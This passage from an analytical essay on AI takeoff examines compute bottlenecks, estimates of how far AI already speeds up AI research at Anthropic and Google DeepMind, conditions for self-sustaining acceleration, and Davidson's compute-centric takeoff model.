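If compute's weight is two-thirds, the σ = 1 condition requires r to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill apply this correction to their central estimates of r. Most were above 1 before the correction, and all are below 1 after it.

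But a hard ceiling doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Suppose σ = 0.83, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and there is enough AI labor to reach the ceiling of 32 immediately. If efficiency had been doubling in 4 months, the next doubling would take about 4 days, and each later one would take 1.41 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain, would take about nine months, after which research would be back to its old pace. At σ = 0.67, with a ceiling of 4, the same gain would take more than six years.

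### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. If a company picks the cheapest mix of chips and researchers for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. When compute gets 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the company raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. If σ is above 1, it buys so much more compute that compute takes a larger share of the budget even though each unit costs less. If σ is below 1, compute's share of the budget falls.

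The estimate of σ from this equation is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. As the best models grow, however, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the input that matters may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with research compute divided by training compute, which adds a term for training compute to the equation. The estimate dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments produces no extra progress.

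| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is mostly fair, but recalculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. With α = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of a little over 300.

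The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to the price of a researcher over the decade. Companies still put a growing share of their money into compute, which in this version implies that they were replacing labor with it. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to the price of a researcher because training runs grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments too, as they would if researchers were of little use without them.

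Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ. σ changed a great deal, which counts against the raw-compute version. But chips got cheaper in the same years that training runs got larger, and 27 observations can't reliably separate the two trends.

The second version has a worse data problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and controlling for training compute also controls for research compute, leaving only headcount to explain. The near-zero σ therefore shows only that staff numbers barely moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn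 that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

The one-third figure looks doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90 percent share for experiments in the same year, which implies a ratio of nine. The sources may define training differently, however. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, both estimates of σ would stay the same, but if the error changed as companies grew, either could be far off.

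*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called their findings inconclusive in September 2026. The sign of the result depends on whether larger training runs raise the need for experimental compute, which is still unclear.

### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Before this estimate, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up of AI research to about sixfold. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argued in reply for a σ much closer to 1.

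One argument is that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide, because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling they imply, though the formula could be wrong in either direction so far outside its usual range.

Davidson also points out that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years its owners can reorganize production around them. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganize their work in days or weeks. But they would still have to find out which new ways of working succeed, which may take experiments.

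Another difference is that AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while the manufacturing figures cover only the number of workers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a speedup of 6 times. If that is right, quality matters a lot within the human range. But these are guesses by eight people, and they don't show whether the gains would continue far above the best human.

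The most important disagreement is about experiments. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and that compute is only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Research labor and experiments therefore both grow during a software intelligence explosion, which removes the fixed input that the bottleneck argument depends on.

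A skeptic can reply that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they make the experiment and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor. Davidson answers that researchers might be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute and so reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments.

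Davidson's own range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, comes from working backward from the maximum speed-up that unlimited labor could produce. With unlimited superintelligent labor, a company could improve every part of its software at once, run smaller experiments, and choose them far better. After discussing such possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". A maximum of 30 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. This is a reasonable check on a parameter with such extreme consequences, but it derives σ from an intuition about how much labor can achieve, which is what σ was supposed to settle. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

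Some improvements to AI, such as better tools around a finished model or better training data, may also need few large experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, the scarcest input limits overall progress. Davidson thinks AI research may instead need only one way around the compute limit.

Davidson concludes that the bottleneck probably won't matter much early in an explosion but could well stop it later. The formula supports this only in part. With 1,000 times the labor, roughly what the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate of the AI workforce would provide, effort rises 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. That threefold difference in pace is large for anyone trying to forecast the first year. With 100,000 times the labor, effort rises 20-fold at σ = 0.83 and 316-fold at σ = 1. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold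 in under a year without new hardware.

### If training runs stop growing

Davidson's historical argument assumes that algorithmic progress and the growth of training runs are separate. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think they aren't. In their tests on small language models, most innovations saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every model size.

The big exception was the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 operations, the advantage of an early transformer grows to 352-fold. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data adds another factor of 3.7 at that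 scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline. If a company trained the same transformer design every year with more compute, its efficiency would appear to grow about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM trained to the same performance, but not at all compared with another standard transformer. If research effort triples annually, attributing that 63 percent to research adds ln 1.63/ln 3 = 0.44 to r, even though the company's researchers have discovered nothing new. This part of the growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

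The 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the size of the models tested, the largest of which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had looked for this kind of scale effect in published results and found it negligible, but they were fitting equations to models that differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues tested for the effect more directly by training the competing designs under similar conditions.

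What would happen if training compute stopped growing while AI researchers kept improving algorithms? Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme equation. Let C be capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute:

C = min(A, T) · T

While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² until the company has more compute, even if the algorithms keep improving. The real cutoff is presumably less sharp. But if new algorithms resemble the transformer, some of what automated researchers invent will be of little use until larger training runs are possible.

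Such algorithms would also be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation with large benefits at scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some might make small models worse. This weakens Davidson's hope that researchers could extrapolate from small runs. The transformer is a less worrying example, since an almost eightfold saving would be hard to miss.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. It estimates how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, a few innovations provide most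 of the gains, so half of the innovations may account for much more or less than half of the progress. Among the innovations that took substantial resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year.

### Experiments on labor and compute

Past data can't settle the question, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most of them do, researchers can learn what they need from small runs, and compute is less of a bottleneck. A third experiment would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms, because an intelligence explosion seems less likely if better data explains most of the progress. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve everything, because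 testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomize labor as well as compute, though they admit this is expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they had twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could show how much each input matters now, but they would reveal little about the ceiling on gains from labor alone. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ from 0.5 to 1, because doubling labor raises effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 41 percent if it is 1.

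Their other suggestion, using AI labor instead of human labor, is more promising because a company can increase AI labor 100-fold or 1,000-fold. With 1,000 times the labor, the formula gives a 2-fold speed-up if σ = 0.5 and an 18-fold speed-up if σ = 0.91. Even a rough experiment could distinguish between these, provided the AI systems were good enough at research to stand in for people.

Some recent studies come close to measuring this on small research tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 could think while doing research and measured how efficiently it used compute for experiments. Efficiency rose with the number of tokens the model produced. In the most demanding setup, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. Its estimated compute efficiency was 1.38 times that of the normal maximum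 setting, at 53 percent higher total cost. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents improving other language models got clear benefits from extra reasoning on school-level mathematics and short programming problems. On harder competition mathematics, about 14 million additional tokens gained one more correct answer, which is within the noise. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy rather than look for a better one. For agents like these, a thousandfold increase in thinking would not be equivalent to the same increase in researchers.

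Studies that vary compute have mixed results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips for eight research topics and found no consistent improvement. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, apparently because the agent designed poor experiments. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 among runs of the same agent and model. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent may use more because its search is already going well. If weak agents can't make good use of extra compute, labor is the scarce input for now, and better agents could make compute scarce again.

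*ComputeWise* (2026) measured how much compute better planning could save. On nine simulated tasks, agents took a median of 1.44 times as long as a well-planned schedule to get the same result, and many wasted time even while keeping the chips busy. Matching that schedule would save about 30 percent of the time. This probably overstates the usual gain, because the tasks were selected for persistent waste and the comparison schedules used information the agents didn't have. A company can also make this saving only once, whereas a speed-up of 30-fold or more would require AI researchers to keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

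## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies already use a lot of AI labor in their own research, so their recent progress is more direct evidence about the feedback loop than results from chess programs or from agents working on small tasks. But published figures for the speed-up range from no significant effect to 12-fold, largely because they measure different things.

### From a faster worker to a faster loop

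Uplift is the factor by which using AI raises output. People often treat a high uplift as a sign that AI progress is about to run away, but several steps lie between the two:

- A worker's uplift is the rise in one person's output.
- A laboratory's research uplift is the rise in the research effort of the whole organization, including the parts that wait for chips.
- Faster growth in capability means that a company's models improve more each year than they used to, for whatever reason.
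- Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would keep speeding up even if human labor and compute stopped growing.

A large increase in researchers' productivity can speed up model progress by much less. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive, and labor has a weight of one third in research effort, roughly its share of spending. If σ is 1, research effort rises by 4^(1/3), or 1.6-fold, because experimental compute has not increased. Algorithmic efficiency then improves at most 1.6 times as fast. Capability also depends on training compute, which has grown 4- to 5-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If efficiency had been tripling each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, algorithms accounted for 42 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Improving algorithms 1.6 times as fast would then make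 capability grow only about 25 percent faster.

Even this gain fades if the uplift stays at four, because improvements keep getting harder to find. With λ and β both at 1 and other research effort tripling each year, algorithmic progress would at first be 59 percent faster than before, then 14 percent faster after one year and 4 percent after two. An acceleration lasts only if uplift keeps rising as the models improve. A laboratory with a constant tenfold uplift would get one burst of progress, while one whose uplift is only 1.2 but rises steeply with each new model might keep accelerating.

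Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to get a temporary "growth spurt". AI may help with only some kinds of improvement, and some of those have low ceilings. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency.

### Why self-reported uplift misleads

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, surveyed technical workers about how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the measure, and a 3-fold increase in speed. METR had expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value. A worker may finish a task three times as fast but gain little if the task was hardly worth doing.

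The respondents estimated their increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. They therefore expected uplift to keep growing but more slowly, rising 25 percent in the second year after a 54 percent rise in the first.

Anthropic's engineers gave the higher figure of about 4, which the company published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what this would mean literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls an uplift that large very unlikely. By October, staff answering informal emoji polls on Slack said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast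 at their own work, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The best-known evidence against trusting such answers is a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks randomly assigned to be done with AI than on those done without it, yet they believed that AI had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on this problem.

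Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason (METR 2026). The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so its estimate of the speedup is probably a lower bound. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who signed up, and the time spent on a task is hard to define when one person runs several agents at once.

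Counting output avoids relying on memory, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the number still implies an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a simple version of the reasoning, the uplift depends heavily on the weight of coding in a researcher's output. If that weight is one third and σ is 1, 8 times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If it is one fifth, output rises only 1.5-fold. Kwa's assumption about quality is also a strong one for code written mostly by AI.

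Benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research either, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. For example, one study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the speed-up from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of the question by an outside group so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and required the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic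 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can easily tell whether an answer is right. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

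| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

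The comparison also depends on the earlier period, because if Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. Adding unreleased internal models makes that reading harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Benchmarks are also getting worse at distinguishing between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

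METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, which would pay for a lot of new staff and chips.

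METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, as Ben Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If that is right, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the index did, because the growth from training compute didn't speed up. Using the growth rates from the earlier example, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.1 times as fast to make capability grow 1.9 times as fast. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing slowly, the figure would be closer to 1.9. Either is a large change for one year, though this calculation counts better data and post-training as algorithmic progress.

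Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check it. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted. Bot Mutiny also describes some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for future access.

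Anthropic's own statements are consistent with a figure near 2. Its August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than 2, as Benzinga (2026) reported. But according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

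Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

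METR's data can't show whether the speedup will compound. The figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, and a company whose pace rose once and then stayed constant could produce the same figure. Anthropic's staff and compute also kept growing, so the data don't show what would happen if those inputs were fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

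### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research a month earlier. It published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with its new model in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

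By late November the company's account had changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) covers an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

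The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Under the law of research progress, steady growth requires ever more research effort, and AI could supply part of the increase. Suppose a company needs its effort to triple each year to stay on trend, but its people and chips only double it. If AI raises effort by another 50 percent, it is a major factor in the company's gains, yet the index shows no acceleration. A steadily rising index is therefore good evidence that progress hasn't accelerated so far, but weak evidence that AI contributes little.

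The difference between the companies is harder to explain. Anthropic may make better use of AI in research, one index may be more sensitive than the other, or Anthropic's slow earlier period may inflate its figure. METR had outside staff and a choice of methods at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind assessed itself, so METR's result deserves more weight, though it covers only Anthropic and not the industry.

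### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to get from uplift to the question that matters for takeoff. Naam's argument drew on their condition, which follows from the law of research progress. Let C be capability. When algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1 percent, it changes the rate of improvement dA/dt in two ways. It makes further improvements harder to find, which the exponent 1−β records, and it makes models more capable, which adds research effort. Write ε(C,A) for the percentage rise in capability from 1 percent more efficiency, and ε(R,C) for the percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent more capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total response exceeds 1:

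(1−β) + λ · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

Moving 1−β to the right and dividing by β gives

r · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

With full automation and no compute bottleneck, 1 percent more efficiency means 1 percent more research effort. The last two factors then multiply to 1, which leaves the familiar condition that r must exceed 1. Today AI does only part of the work, so the product of those two factors can be well below 1.

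To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point multiplies capability by e, or about 2.7. The choice of scale does not affect the product, because a larger unit raises one factor and lowers the other. Across models, the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or 4.5 points per doubling. The researchers assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which gives ε(C,A) = 6.5. With r = 1, the middle factor must then be above 1/6.5, or 0.15 per index point.

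Anthropic's fourfold uplift, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, is only ln 4 / 16 = 0.09 per point. Under the higher, disputed estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5) = 0.07, and this uplift exceeds it.

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Required rise in effort per index point | Required uplift over 16 points | Loop strength at 2-fold uplift | Loop strength at 4-fold uplift |
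|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 | 11.7 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 | 3.2 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Only one combination in the table exceeds 1, and it uses the highest estimate of progress and an uplift that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

It also treats a worker's uplift as the whole laboratory's. Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output tends to rise by less, because research needs more than labor. If labor has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift for workers raises research effort 1.6-fold, or 0.03 per index point. The loop strength is then only 0.39, even with tenfold efficiency gains.

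Using a high uplift and a high r together may also count the same contribution twice. If AI caused some of the tenfold progress, its contribution belongs in the growth of research effort, which is the denominator of r. Suppose more people and chips tripled effort in a year and AI doubled it again. Effort then grew sixfold, so r falls from 2.1 to 1.3 and the bar rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

But averaging over 16 points could also hide a loop that has recently become much stronger. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 0.09, but the value for the last six points would be ln(4/1.5)/6 = 0.16, enough for self-sustaining acceleration even with threefold efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that models are getting better at the harder parts of research. When Anthropic compared its models'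 choices with its researchers' at decision points in AI research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models released in 2025.

A second method, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, doesn't rely on surveys. It treats an index point as equivalent to a certain percentage of extra AI researchers, and multiplies that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running them. Older estimates imply that one point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. At the high end of that range, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the bar of 0.15. At the low end, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. With the bar at 0.07, the required share is between about a quarter and a half. No company publishes the share it spends on AI researchers. It is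 probably still low, but OpenAI's coding assistants increased their share of the company's research compute 100-fold in six months, which suggests that spending on AI researchers could rise quickly too.

Most of these calculations put the current feedback loop below the threshold, but the margin is too small to be reassuring. The inputs are uncertain by factors of two or more, and the least certain one, how strongly research effort responds to capability, is also the most likely to be rising.

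### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the measurements that would narrow these estimates. They consider three the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided between inputs, and how much AI contributes, measured directly.

| Quantity | Data they ask for |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training |
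| Growth of research effort | Total research spending each year, with a price index; spending on staff, data, experiments and AI researchers; staff by seniority and role |
| Response of research effort to capability | Randomized trials of more capable models; results of autonomous AI on real training problems; the share of technical advances that AI produces; interviews with staff about AI's weaknesses |
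| Response of capability to efficiency | Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training |

The price index is necessary because chips get cheaper quickly while salaries don't, so doubling spending can buy much more than twice the effort.

The randomized trials would compare work with a better model to work with a slightly worse one, because the condition depends on how much more researchers achieve with the better model. METR instead compared work with AI to work without it. A company could assign the newest model to some teams and its predecessor to others. This might also solve METR's recruitment problem, since people who refuse to work without AI may be willing to work with the previous model.

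Some of this information already exists. The evidence that METR saw at Anthropic but couldn't publish includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up. That is a reasonable objection to publishing methods, but a weaker one to publishing yearly growth rates and spending shares. Those figures would reveal much less about how the company does its research, and they would be enough to fill in much of the condition.

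## Running a takeoff model: four models and what they assume

Most of these measurements aren't public, so anyone who wants a takeoff forecast now has to work with ranges. The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the forecaster picks a range of plausible values for each input. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates how AI progress would unfold, and repeats this thousands of times. When forecasters report a 57 percent chance of some outcome, they mean that 57 percent of the runs ended that way. That figure is a good estimate of the real-world probability only if the ranges and the equations are about right.

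These four models cover the main choices in modeling takeoff and differ mostly in which parts of the feedback loop they include. Tom Davidson worked on three of them, so they are not independent.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy splits takeoff into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

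The evidence for this gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson compared the two models and guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about a 100,000-fold increase, might cross the gap. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. A 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and if that trend held up to a brain ten times as large, the gain would be 120 points, probably enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger AI model might need 100 times the training compute, so on this argument the gap is only 100-fold. Davidson admits that the extrapolation is heroic.

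The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. After that, inputs to hardware research grow by 17 percent a year and labor in software research by 25 percent. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a cap. Without help from AI itself, effective compute would then grow about threefold a year, and crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years.

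But AI starts to help long before it can do everything. Suppose it takes over half of all research tasks. People can move to the other half, which doubles the labor on each remaining task, so research output at least doubles. Output can rise further if AI does far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, until the remaining human tasks hold everything back. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by somewhere between

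1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3

That is 2 to 8 times for half of the tasks and 4 to 64 times for three-quarters. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more tasks and speeds up research again. In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without this loop and about 5 years with it. The first figure is 12 years rather than eight because the full model includes some delays that the eight-year calculation ignores.

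The headline figure of three years is the median of 10,000 simulations. It is lower than the best-guess scenario's figure partly because Davidson redrew any set of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy. This removed many of the large gaps and brought the median gap down to about 2,000-fold. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median also depends on the definition of takeoff, rising to 4.3 years in the same simulations when takeoff is measured by tasks in software and hardware research instead of tasks in the whole economy.

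Davidson also varied each input on its own, and the two that mattered most were the compute needed to train human-level AI and the size of the gap. When he lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations (with 2020 algorithms), the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the distance left to human-level AI. Another is that if human-level AI takes little compute to train, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, and a company can cross much of the gap just by buying more. The next most important inputs were the parallelization penalty and the returns to software research.

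Davidson adjusted the simulated range because he thought that AI might jump across the gap suddenly, which the equations don't allow, and that otherwise ordinary delays in building and using AI would slow takeoff. His final estimate kept the median of three years but put the 10th percentile at 0.3 years and the 90th at 20.

The model is now mainly of historical interest because some inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency for training human-level AI doubled every 2.5 years, a deliberately conservative choice. Even the oldest standard estimate of the doubling time for language models is about eight months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap closes in four years without any help from AI. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the inputs moves the model's median date for human-level AI from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

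### Davidson and Houlden's fixed-compute model

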